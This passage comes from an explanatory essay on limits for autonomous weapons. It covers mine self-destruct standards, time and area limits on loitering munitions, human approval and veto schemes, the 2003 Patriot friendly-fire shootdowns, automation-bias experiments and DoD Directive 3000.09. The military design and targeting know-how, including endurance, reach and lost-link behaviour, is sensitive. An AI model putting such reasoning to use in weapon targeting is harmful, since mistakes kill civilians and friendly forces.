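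A planner could guard against this by adding to every record the date when somebody last compared it with a picture. Software could then reject any target whose date is too old, just as it rejects a position inside a no-fire area. The rule would have to cover records of targets as well as hospitals and schools, because the school in Minab was listed as a target. A person would also have to make the comparison before each new date was entered, since a program that renewed the date automatically would make a ten-year-old mistake appear current.

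## Time limits and weapons that disarm themselves

An expiry date on a target record keeps a force from launching an attack based on old information. The information keeps ageing after launch, and a time limit on the weapon caps how old it can get. The oldest legal limit of this kind is in Hague Convention VIII of 1907, which covers sea mines. According to lagen.nu's *Hague Convention (VIII) on Submarine Mines, 1907*, the heavy use of mines in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905 made states want a rule to protect neutral trade.

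### One hour for a drifting mine

The convention forbids drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of the person who laid them losing control of them. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must become harmless when it misses.

The one-hour limit for a drifting mine starts when control ends. A time limit for an armed drone would likewise need to start when the drone loses its link. The hour also limits how far the mine can travel while armed. In a current of 4 kilometres an hour, it drifts 4 kilometres before it disarms, but in a full day it would drift almost 100 kilometres, into waters where nobody expects it.

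Hague Convention VIII of 1907 sets no fixed deadline for disarming anchored mines that stay in place. States promised only to do their utmost to make these mines harmless "within a limited time", and to announce the danger zones once nobody was watching them. Navies without suitable mines had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible". The convention applies only if every country in the war is a party to it. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a US Naval War College article, finds that, partly for this reason, the convention has never strictly applied in any war. The convention also doesn't cover modern mines that react to a ship without contact. The article nevertheless concludes that it influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that grow out of what states do.

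### A thousand mines after 120 days

The standard for land mines is far more exact. The United Nations' *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, sets two limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At most 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. To meet the second limit, each mine also needs a backup called self-deactivation, in which a part the mine can't work without, such as its battery, runs out for good.

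If an army scatters 1,000 mines and all of them activate, at least 900 must have blown up by day 30. Of the 100 that may remain, only one may still work on day 120, so the backup has to disable 99 out of 100. If f is the share of mines that fail to self-destruct, and b is the share of those in which the backup fails as well, the standard requires

f × b ≤ 0.001

If the self-destruct mechanism's failure rate, f, is 0.1, the backup's failure rate, b, can be at most 0.01. A more reliable self-destruct mechanism allows a less reliable backup, so if f is 0.02, b can be 0.05.

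Makers have to measure b on mines whose self-destruct mechanism has already failed, because one cause can affect both mechanisms. For example, a battery may be too cold to set off the charge in January, then recover in April and make the mine work again. The protocol therefore requires the battery's exhaustion to be irreversible.

Even a perfect backup leaves 100 lumps of explosive on the ground. Nobody can tell by looking whether one still works, so a clearance team has to treat them all as live.

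The protocol has 107 parties, according to the United Nations. It still matters for countries that stayed out of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The protocol requires scattered anti-vehicle mines to have a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, and a backup for it, only "to the extent feasible", and it doesn't cover anti-ship mines.

### What a clearance team found in Kuwait

Most public data on failures comes from GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the US Congress's auditors on mines in the 1991 Gulf War. The figures it cites for American self-destructing mines vary widely.

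| Origin of the figure | What failed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The Defense Department's mine programme office | Self-destruction | 0.01% |
| Army field manual, 1998 | Self-destruction | 2–5% |
| Army study of artillery-fired anti-tank mines, 2000 | Mines that were duds | Over 7% with short timers, over 10% with long ones |
| Test of 564 mines from the Volcano system | Mines that failed in any way | 11.7% |

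Part of the difference comes from how failures are counted. The 66 failures in the Volcano test include 24 mines that never armed and six that exploded early, and testers classed only one as a dud that could still explode.

The programme office also reported that it had tested almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground and none had stayed live. That result gives 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one mine in 20,000 stays live under those conditions. But conditions in war are different. Army manuals warn that the mines become less reliable on sand, snow, hillsides and hard surfaces, and in Kuwait the Marines found that blowing sand buried the mines.

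US forces reported using about 118,000 of these mines in the Gulf War. At a failure rate of 0.01 per cent, about 12 should have been left over. A contractor that cleared one of seven sectors in Kuwait reported 1,977 duds. The Department of Defense (2004) called the contractor's data unreliable because it listed 746 duds of an artillery-fired type, though US forces had fired only 432 of them. The objection is fair, but excluding every mine of that type still leaves 1,231, about a hundred times the expected number. GAO adds that the department offered no data of its own, and that the department's project manager had visited the clearance work and thought the records accurate.

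This evidence fits the treaty standard better than it fits the programme office's claims. The contractor found 1,026 anti-personnel duds, and US forces had used 27,967 such mines, so at least 3.7 per cent failed if the contractor identified them correctly. The true rate is higher if there were more duds in the other sectors and in Iraq, but there is no evidence that it exceeded 10 per cent. It is harder to judge how well the backup worked. Members of the clearance team believed that they had seen duds explode without any visible cause more than a year after the war, when every battery should have been dead for months. They suspected that the desert heat had set them off.

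Timers are also inexact. The American mines start to blow themselves up after 80 per cent of the set time, so a four-hour minefield begins to disappear after 3 hours and 12 minutes. Disposal teams wait 22 days before they approach a mine with a 15-day timer. Between the first self-destructions and the end of the waiting period, an army cannot rely on the minefield for protection or assume that it is gone.

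A time limit also doesn't help people who don't know when it began. The Air Force flew more than 35 missions with scatterable mines without recording them, and American ground units later found themselves driving through the minefields. A former Pentagon official told Human Rights Watch that many officers would never use scatterable mines in their own area, because they wouldn't risk their soldiers' lives on a promise that the timers would work.

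### Nine hours over a radar site

Unlike a mine, a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft with a built-in warhead, can search for its target, circling until it finds one or runs out of time. The best-known example is the Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) builds to destroy air-defence radars. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) describes it from public material, much of it the manufacturer's own. The Harpy flies to a programmed area and searches for radar signals that match a preset list. When it detects one, it can dive at the source without human approval. It can stay in the air for nine hours.

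If the radar goes silent, the Harpy breaks off its attack and circles again. This abort function needs no radio link, but it responds only to the radar going silent, so a radar that is still transmitting remains a target even if a column of refugees is beside it. The munition also remains dangerous after breaking off, because it keeps searching until its time is up.

Most of the Harpy's value to a commander comes from the nine hours it can stay in the air. A radar crew that knows a Harpy is overhead may keep its radar switched off, which leaves the air defence unable to detect aircraft even though the Harpy has not attacked. A crew that knew the Harpy had to stop searching after 30 minutes could wait until then and switch the radar back on. A short limit therefore makes the weapon less useful militarily, and commanders will be tempted to set a long one.

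IAI's *HARPY NG* (2025) advertises the newer Harpy NG as "fully autonomous". If it can't find its target, its operators can have it programmed to crash in a chosen area, which combines a time limit with an area limit, or to attack a secondary target. Under the second option, a failed search triggers an attack when the information from before launch is at its oldest.

IAI's Harop adds cameras and a remote operator. According to IAI's *HAROP* (2025), it also flies for nine hours, but the operator supervises it and can call off the attack. The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022) explains that the operator can then use the same munition against another target. An operator watching the video might notice the refugees and call off the attack, but only while the link works. The endurance limit applies even if the link fails.

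### Why time and area limits belong together

A munition that doesn't have to come back can spend its whole flight moving away from its launcher. At speed v, it can reach any point within a distance vT in time T, so in still air the area within reach is

A = π(vT)²

| Flight time at 100 km/h | Distance | Area within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 50 km | 7,854 km² |
| 2 hours | 200 km | 125,664 km² |
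| 9 hours | 900 km | 2.5 million km² |

Cutting the time from two hours to 30 minutes divides the distance by four and the area by sixteen. The last row shows what the distance and area would be after nine hours with no other limit. A wind of 30 kilometres an hour moves the centre of the circle 60 kilometres in two hours.

These speeds are realistic. AeroVironment's *Switchblade 600* lists a cruising speed of at least 104 kilometres an hour and an endurance of at least 40 minutes for this American munition. It could fly 69 kilometres in that time, so with only a 40-minute time limit it could reach anywhere in an area of about 15,000 square kilometres. That is half the size of Belgium and too large for any staff to check for civilians.

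A munition confined to 100 square kilometres can still pose a problem if it is allowed to circle there for nine hours, because an area that is empty at night may be busy by morning. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, argue that as these weapons have become able to fly farther and longer, it has become harder to foresee where, when and against whom they will use force. They recommend limits on both distance and flight time. Diplomats in Geneva are also discussing limits on duration.

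If the drone's navigation fails five minutes before its time limit, the drone can stray at most about 8 kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour.

### When the time runs out

In the Naval Postgraduate School's flow charts, a search that exceeds its time limit counts as a failure and the mission continues. When a weapon's time runs out, it must also become safe, and every way of doing that creates its own danger.

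| Action | What it requires | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Enough fuel and a permitted route home | An armed vehicle passes over friendly troops and towns, and its own side may shoot at it |
| Disarm | A mechanism that nothing can reverse by accident | The explosive remains, and whoever finds it can't tell that it is safe |
| Sink | Water deep enough to keep people away | Fishing nets can catch the wreck, and an enemy can salvage it in the shallows |
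| Self-destruct | A place with nobody nearby | The explosion or the debris kills people, and a failure leaves a dud |

A drone that has to return to base spends much of its mission travelling. If it has four hours of fuel and works 150 kilometres from base, flying at 100 kilometres an hour, it travels for three hours and has one hour left to search. It has to turn back when it has an hour and a half of fuel left, even if the search looks promising. A munition that isn't designed to land can't return to base.

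When its time limit expires, an armed drone should disarm first, as it should at a geofence. It can then fly home, or to an empty area if it can't get home. Self-destruction is better as a last resort, because a timer can't detect whether anyone is underneath. The weapon should also need a continuous supply of power to stay armed, like the mine with its battery, so that it becomes safe if its electronics fail, without having to carry out an instruction.

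The deadline for firing has to allow for the weapon's flight time. If a missile takes 40 seconds to reach its target and nothing may explode after 06:00, the drone's last permitted shot is at 05:59:20.

### Facts that change during the flight

Suppose that an event that would make an attack unlawful, such as a family sheltering next to a radar, happens on average once every 20 hours in a district of 100 square kilometres. If these events come at random, the chance of at least one within T hours is 1 − e^(−T/20), where e is about 2.718. That is 2.5 per cent for a flight of 30 minutes, 9.5 per cent for two hours and 36 per cent for nine. Halving the district's area would roughly halve the rate of such events, so it would lower the chance about as much as halving the flight time.

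The chance never falls to zero, because the family may arrive in the first minute. The calculation also assumes that the staff's information was correct at launch. If the last photographs were already six hours old, they will be six and a half hours old after a 30-minute flight, and the chance rises from 2.5 to 28 per cent. A limit on flight time, however short, would not have saved the school in Minab, because the target record was years out of date.

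The time limit should therefore run from the last observation of the target area rather than from launch. A fixed cutoff time is still useful for predictable changes, such as farm workers entering the fields at 06:00, and a limit on flight time caps the distance if everything else fails. A planner can set all three and let the earliest one apply. If the photographs date from 22:00 and are good for six hours, a drone that takes off at 03:00 with a two-hour flight limit has to stop firing at 04:00, although its flight limit runs until 05:00.

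## Approval before firing

Permission to fire is required mainly because a person who looks at the drone's pictures just before the shot might notice people whom a deadline wouldn't protect, such as a family that happens to stop beside the radar at 01:00. In the Naval Postgraduate School's hospital-ship scenario, the permission requirement saves the ship. But armed forces use "approval" for several arrangements, and some of them don't require anybody to look at the pictures.

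### Individual approval, advance approval and veto

| Form | What the person judges | What happens if the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Individual approval | One proposed attack | The weapon holds fire |
| Advance approval | A list of conditions, before any target has appeared | The weapon attacks whatever meets the conditions |
| Veto | An attack that the weapon is about to make | The weapon fires |

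*Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, calls individual approval "management by consent" and the veto "management by exception". Navies have long used vetoes between people, and the Australian Army Research Centre describes "command by veto" at sea as a delegation of command authority.

Let x be a possible attack and g(x) a person's approval of it. Individual approval is the rule

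fire(x) → g(x)

With advance approval, the commander lists conditions K₁ to Kₙ instead, and the rule becomes

fire(x) → K₁(x) ∧ K₂(x) ∧ … ∧ Kₙ(x)

The rule no longer includes the approval of x. It contains only other constraints, such as an area limit, a deadline and a target type, and it has all their weaknesses, so a false satellite signal can defeat the approval too. A veto adds the condition ¬v(x), where v(x) means that somebody has stopped the attack in time.

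*Losing the Loop*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies in Washington, describes the same shift in general terms. It says that as autonomy increases, people exercise their judgement by setting limits beforehand, and nobody deliberates at the moment of action. *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) accepts this for operations too fast or too slow for human attention. It proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients settle their medical treatment before they lose the ability to decide. Commanders would first have to learn from exercises and trials how the weapon behaves. The medical comparison is imperfect because a weapon's directive concerns other people rather than the person who gives it, and software applies it literally, without a doctor to interpret it.

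### Conditions written by a ship's crew

The US Navy's Aegis system, which defends warships against aircraft and missiles, has used advance approval for decades. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper by a US Navy commander, explains how this works. Before a deployment, the crew collects the characteristics of likely threats and enters if-then rules called doctrine statements. The rules sort radar contacts by position, course, speed, identity, category (air, surface or underwater) and response to an electronic identification signal. If a contact meets the conditions for a threat, Aegis can choose a weapon and fire without further human action. The crew should rewrite the statements when the ship moves to a region with different threats.

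A hypothetical statement might authorise fire at any air contact that is within 20 nautical miles, is approaching at more than 500 metres a second, and gives no friendly reply. The speed condition excludes airliners and most returning fighters, but it also excludes every subsonic missile. To cover those missiles, the crew might add a statement for contacts that approach at more than 200 metres a second at an altitude below 1,000 metres, but a friendly fighter with a broken transponder could meet those conditions while descending to land.

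If each statement authorises fire on its own, the full rule is

E = (K₁ ∧ K₂ ∧ K₃) ∨ (L₁ ∧ L₂ ∧ L₃ ∧ L₄)

Adding an advance approval can permit more attacks but, unlike adding a constraint, can't rule any out, so a long list of doctrine statements isn't necessarily cautious.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that people can in principle specify the behaviour of Aegis and the Army's Patriot completely, because both run on fixed if-then code. In practice this is difficult. Operators told Montgomery that they lacked confidence in Aegis partly because they didn't understand how its if-then statements interact, and partly because weather and coastlines can make radar show contacts that don't exist.

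The Navy therefore normally adds individual approval. It writes a requirement for a human decision into the doctrine statements and uses a key-operated Fire Inhibit Switch that disables the missile launchers. Operators regard the decision to fire as the captain's.

Montgomery objects that approval takes too long. A radar 15 metres above the sea cannot detect a missile flying at 10 metres until it is about 29 kilometres away, because the curve of the earth hides it. A missile travelling at 280 metres a second covers that distance in 104 seconds, but one at three times the speed of sound takes only 28. If the captain takes 20 seconds to approve, the crew has 84 seconds left in the slower case and 8 in the faster one. *Rules of engagement policies automation for Ballistic Missile Defense System*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, likewise finds it unfeasible for people to do more than override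 the computer in missile defence.

A captain's decision to fire can also be wrong. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 fighters over the Red Sea while their carrier was conducting flight operations. One missile hit a fighter, whose crew ejected, and the other missed. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the Navy released its findings a year later. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, investigators called the incident entirely avoidable. The captain had "low situational awareness", and the team in the ship's information centre couldn't restore it.

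### A Tornado that looked like a missile

Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, requires an operator to authorise each engagement in semi-automatic mode. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else it could hit.

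Patriot had a much more crowded sky to deal with during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 22 March, by British time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile destroyed it and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out what the battery's crew had to go on:

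1. The computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria were broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, not just those that Iraq might have.
2. The symbol on the screen indicated that the missile was coming straight at the battery.
3. The battery sent an identification signal and received no reply. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The battery could have tried a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded the codes.
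4. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio, and had no wider picture of the air traffic.

The crew fired in self-defence, as its rules of engagement allowed. Those rules amounted to advance approval to fire, with the classification, the direction and the missing reply as conditions. The crew still had to decide to launch, but that decision added little protection because it was based on the same information the computer had used, shown on the computer's own screen.

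Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence puts it at about one minute, whereas *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army education site, counts three minutes from classification to destruction, including the missile's flight. The crew might have had time to ask the neighbouring battery about friendly aircraft if it had a minute, but not if it had ten seconds. The British board found that simply waiting would probably have prevented the shootdown, since the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the US Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

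The American investigation found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service (2004).

### An order that fired a missile by accident

After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, commanders wanted another check before each shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but switched the launchers to standby, so a launcher couldn't fire until someone made it ready.

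On 2 April two batteries and their command centre mistook a Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi ballistic missile. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), each unit's report made the others more confident. Such agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems if the reports share a cause. Two radars that each raise a false alarm 1 per cent of the time will both be wrong once in 10,000 cases if their errors are independent, but could both be wrong as often as once in 100 if the same interference affects them.

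Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. The officer in charge at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare the launchers, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at once. The missile searched for a ballistic missile that didn't exist, found the F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to US Central Command's summary, as reported by The Washington Post, the centre instead ordered the launch of two missiles. If Hawley is right, the permission requirement failed because the same order could mean "prepare" or "fire". Approval to fire should have its own command, used for nothing else.

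US Patriot units fired at nine real ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of their engagements were mistakes. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, nevertheless judged the missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine missiles did any damage. It also counted 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Only about one flight in 20,000 was shot down, but these mistakes were a large share of engagements because there were few real targets.

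### What the Army changed

*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports that a 2003 Army briefing recommended running Patriot manually, keeping batteries in contact with others and marking safe areas for friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board also wanted more operator control and safe return corridors. A corridor would have been a useful extra condition for the Tornado, which was returning at the published height and speed. The British recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure and a check with ground controllers after each take-off.

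The Air Force imposed the strictest rule. After the F/A-18 was shot down, it withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required specific authorisation for each shot. Hawley considers this impractical against ballistic missiles because there is often too little time to ask. The new rule did no harm only because, by luck, no more missiles came.

Hawley reports that the Army later taught operators to question the computer's classification and added oversight to the chain of decisions. It also tried a larger command post, because two people in a van no longer seemed enough. When the Army tested this arrangement with new software, errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent". Hawley gives no rates and adds that the test crews had too little training.

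### Experiments on supervision

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured such errors in the laboratory in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They had 80 students carry out a simulated flight task that included watching gauges. Some students also had a computer aid that announced problems and recommended responses. The aid was usually right, but only the gauges were always right.

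Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the problems it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 3 per cent of the same problems. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

A supervisor with a veto may miss a problem that the software hasn't announced, while one who must approve each attack may wrongly agree with the software. Individual approval still has some value. If software proposes 100 attacks and 5 are wrong, an approver who accepts 65 per cent of the wrong ones prevents one or two of them.

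A more recent experiment resembles targeting more closely. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, briefly showed volunteers a series of images marked as friend or enemy. The volunteers then had to classify one from memory and decide whether to fire on it. A robot gave its opinion, which was in fact random, and the volunteers could change their minds. They reversed most of the decisions the robot disagreed with, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than chance.

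These percentages don't carry over to war, because the participants had little training and nobody's life depended on their decisions. Holbrook's task also made people unsure on purpose, which made it more reasonable to listen to advice. A trained crew might do better, but it might also be tired, frightened or, like the Patriot crews, trained to trust the machine. Still, the experiments make it unsafe to assume that a person who presses a button to approve an attack has checked it independently. JAPCC suggests requiring operators to criticise the software's reasoning and ask what-if questions, except when there is almost no time.

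An easy improvement would be for a navy to measure its own operators' error rate by inserting false proposals into routine training and recording how many the operators approve.

### When nobody can answer

Approval before firing requires communication between the operator and the vehicle. If the link is lost, the vehicle can't request approval, so its order has to specify one of three responses.

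| Response | Advantage | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire and wait | A person can still decide if the link comes back | The target escapes, and the vehicle uses up fuel |
| Return | The force keeps the vehicle | An enemy can send every vehicle home with a jammer |
| Act on earlier authority | The mission continues | Nobody judges the attack on present facts |

A veto is the most misleading of these arrangements because the weapon can't distinguish a supervisor who agrees from one whose objection was jammed. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, the Institute for National Strategic Studies requires that people be able to intervene immediately and that warnings reach them early enough to act. Designers could build this into the weapon by making it hold fire unless it receives a regular signal that a supervisor is watching. This makes the veto safer, but it also lets the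 enemy stop attacks by jamming the signal, as under individual approval.

The US military faced this dilemma after the 1991 Gulf War, when it developed LOCAAS, a small munition that could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack missile launchers it recognised. The Pentagon never fielded it because the risk of hitting the wrong target seemed too high, according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021), a paper by a former US deputy secretary of defense. A data link would have let a person approve its targets, but would have added cost and given the enemy something to attack.

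"Earlier authority" can mean that a person approved an attack on one particular tank half a minute ago, or on any tank in a district last night. The first is still approval of an individual target, though slightly out of date.

### Jammed drones in Ukraine

Ukraine's small attack drones mostly rely on approval given shortly before the strike. Jamming is often worst near the target, where a drone also flies so low that hills and buildings block its radio signal. If the drone carries a guidance module, the operator selects a target on the video, and the drone then follows it without a radio link. The company Auterion announced in July 2025 that it would supply 33,000 such kits under a Pentagon contract.

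A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers its last kilometre in 36 seconds, so the approval is at most that old on impact, compared with up to nine hours for a Harpy. Even in 36 seconds, somebody can run into the road, and the software may lose a tank in smoke and lock onto the vehicle beside it.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. That would save several drones for each target destroyed, which helps explain why an army under attack wants its drones to continue when the operator loses the video feed. The estimate doesn't cover how often the drones hit something other than what the operator chose.

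Both armies also use drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable. Radio jamming can't break this link, so the operator can watch and steer until impact. The cable limits the range, adds weight and can snag or break. It is still the better choice for flights short enough for the cable, because it keeps a person in control without a new rule for what the drone does when it loses its link.

### Uncrewed combat aircraft

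The US Air Force is developing jet-powered drones, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly with crewed fighters. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October. In February 2026 the Air Force announced that it was integrating mission software from Collins Aerospace and Shield AI into the two aircraft. The software can fly the aircraft while a person gives it tasks, so the aircraft is not necessarily lost if the link fails.

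Air Force officials have said that a person will decide whether to use lethal force. If communications fail, the Pentagon's directive on autonomy bars semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles from selecting and attacking targets that an authorised operator hasn't already selected. A drone that lost contact could therefore finish attacking an enemy fighter that a pilot had assigned to it, but it couldn't choose a second one. The Air Force would need a different approval for an aircraft that could do that.

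Requiring approval before firing is riskier in air combat than over a road, because an enemy fighter may fire on the drone or on the crewed aircraft beside it within seconds. The drone can reduce this risk by flying close to its human pilot, since a short, directional link is harder to jam than one to a distant ground station.

### Which attacks need a person

Work argues against requiring a person to supervise every step. One American bomb dispenser releases 40 small munitions that each look for an armoured vehicle and strike within seconds, so approving each strike would require 40 operators. Work warns that such a requirement could lead commanders to return to less precise, unguided weapons. According to an analysis he cites, mistaken identification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, and people made most of those mistakes.

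The last point is weaker than it looks, because people did most of the identifying in Afghanistan and so would have made most of the mistakes even if machines were worse at it. The argument about speed is much stronger, at least for a ship under missile attack with hundreds of sailors aboard. With an unmanned vehicle, waiting for approval usually risks only losing the target or the vehicle.

*Machines Under Command*, an opinion piece in The American Mind, proposes that commanders set a weapons control status for autonomous weapons, as they do for air-defence crews, and take responsibility for the consequences. This would make the advance approval explicit, though the weapon would still lack a human crew's freedom to hold fire.

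One compromise is to require individual approval only for uncertain or dangerous cases. Work's approach would allow this by placing human review at the points in an attack where it is practical and useful. If software makes 200 proposals a day and 180 concern warships far from any other traffic, an officer who reviews only the other 20 can spend ten times as long on each.

It is difficult to decide which 20 to refer to a person. The choice should depend on facts that don't come from the classification, such as whether the target is on a friendly return route, near buildings or outside the area covered by the latest photographs. A rule that refers only low-confidence targets would not have protected the Tornado, because the computer showed the Patriot crew a clear symbol for a missile.

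The radar-hunting drone's order could then allow it to attack a listed radar in open fields with advance approval until the photographs expired. Within 300 metres of any building, it would have to send a picture and wait for approval before firing. If the link was down, it would not attack that radar, even if its software had identified the target with high confidence.

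## What US policy and the Geneva talks require

An order like the radar-hunting drone's must also follow official rules. The US military has had a directive on autonomous weapons since 2012. In Geneva, 128 countries are negotiating over these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose Protocol II set the standard for scattered mines. Both the directive and the main public draft from Geneva call for limits on time and area, but neither gives a number for those limits.

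### The 2012 and 2023 directives

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, governs how the US armed forces develop, test and use weapons with autonomous functions. The department issued the first version in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| If the weapon can't keep to them | It stops, or must "seek" further input from an operator | It stops, or must "obtain" that input |
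| What testing and training must do | "Ensure" that the weapon behaves this way | "Provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Lost link | A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle may not choose new targets | No separate rule |

Scharre, who led the group that drafted the policy's first version, concludes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the Pentagon can no longer field autonomous weapons without time and geographic limits. He is right, but the limits only have to match what commanders and operators intend. Even the whole area that a Harpy can reach in nine hours would satisfy the clause if a commander intended it, though the law of armed conflict might still forbid the mission.

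The directive's glossary doesn't define "engagement" either. If an engagement begins only when the drone selects a radar, the clause doesn't cover the hours the drone has already spent searching.

Read literally, the word "seek" in the 2012 version allowed a weapon to continue once it had sent a request, even if jamming blocked the answer. The 2023 version changed "seek" to "obtain", which requires an answer, so a weapon that has lost its link and can't keep to its limits has to stop.

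Scharre calls "sufficient confidence" a softer requirement than "ensure". It is also more realistic, since no test can rule out every failure, but somebody has to decide how much confidence is enough. Under the 2023 glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, but the glossary doesn't specify those levels.

The 2012 version of DoD Directive 3000.09 barred semi-autonomous combat aircraft from picking a new target after losing their link, but the 2023 version omits this rule. An aircraft designed to pick new targets in that situation would now count as an autonomous weapon and would normally need approval from senior officials. Those officials could also approve exceptions under the 2012 version, so the practical difference may be small, though designers no longer have a plain rule against it.

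### Testing and senior review

The directive requires realistic tests against enemies who adapt and take countermeasures. Its list of possible causes of failure includes jamming, false signals and decoys. Level 3 of the Naval Postgraduate School's qualification scale, which leaves out deception, doesn't meet this standard.

Under the directive, software changes made after the first operational tests need further testing. Testers examine each new "operating state", and a change in how the system moves between states may require testing the whole weapon again. The Pentagon's director of operational testing decides when a full retest is necessary. The directive describes these changes in terms of states and the moves between them, which would suit the school's flow charts.

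These rules cover the weapon, but how they apply to a mission order is less clear. If every new chart counted as a change in how the system moves between states, each order could require a new round of trials, which no force could manage. If no new chart counted, a tested drone could fly with an order that nobody had tested. It would be sensible to test the drone's behaviours and constraints once, then check each new arrangement of them before launch.

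Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

At the first review, officials verify that the design keeps engagements within the intended time and area and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check the test plans and a preliminary legal review. At the second review, they check the test results, the training, the controls and a completed legal review. The second review does not include the time and area requirement, so checking it at that stage depends on the testers.

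A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. If they approved the radar-hunting drone for empty desert, a commander can't order it over farmland without a new review.

### Exemptions and waivers

Some weapons skip the senior review, although the rules on testing, time and area still apply to them:

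- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and that target equipment rather than people
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend unmanned vehicles, again against equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical means, such as jamming, against equipment

Scharre points out that the third exemption, new in 2023, allows the Pentagon to put a supervised weapon like Aegis on an uncrewed vessel without special approval. It doesn't require the attack to be sudden or massed, so it is broader than the exemption for crewed ships. It should be narrower, because automatic defence is easiest to justify when it saves a crew.

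Mines are outside the directive altogether.

To qualify for the second exemption, a supervised weapon must let operators intervene and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. The vehicle in the Naval Postgraduate School's pirate mission seems to fit the exemption in other ways, because it defends a crewed merchant ship and fires at boats. However, in the draft orders, no arrow leads to the step where people can interrupt the attack. Unless the vehicle had some other way to stop, it would need the full review.

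The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. In 2012, as Scharre reads it, the three reviewing officials had to request a waiver together, whereas under the 2023 wording any one of them can. The 2012 waiver provision expressly left the legal review in place, and the 2023 provision has no such exception. However, another part of the 2023 directive still requires the armed services to review every weapon's legality, even when the Deputy Secretary grants a waiver.

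Outsiders can't tell how strictly the Pentagon applies these requirements. Officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review process, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). A legislative text, AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, would make reporting waivers a requirement of US law.

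### An update due in September 2026

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so it is worth checking for a newer version before relying on the 2023 wording.

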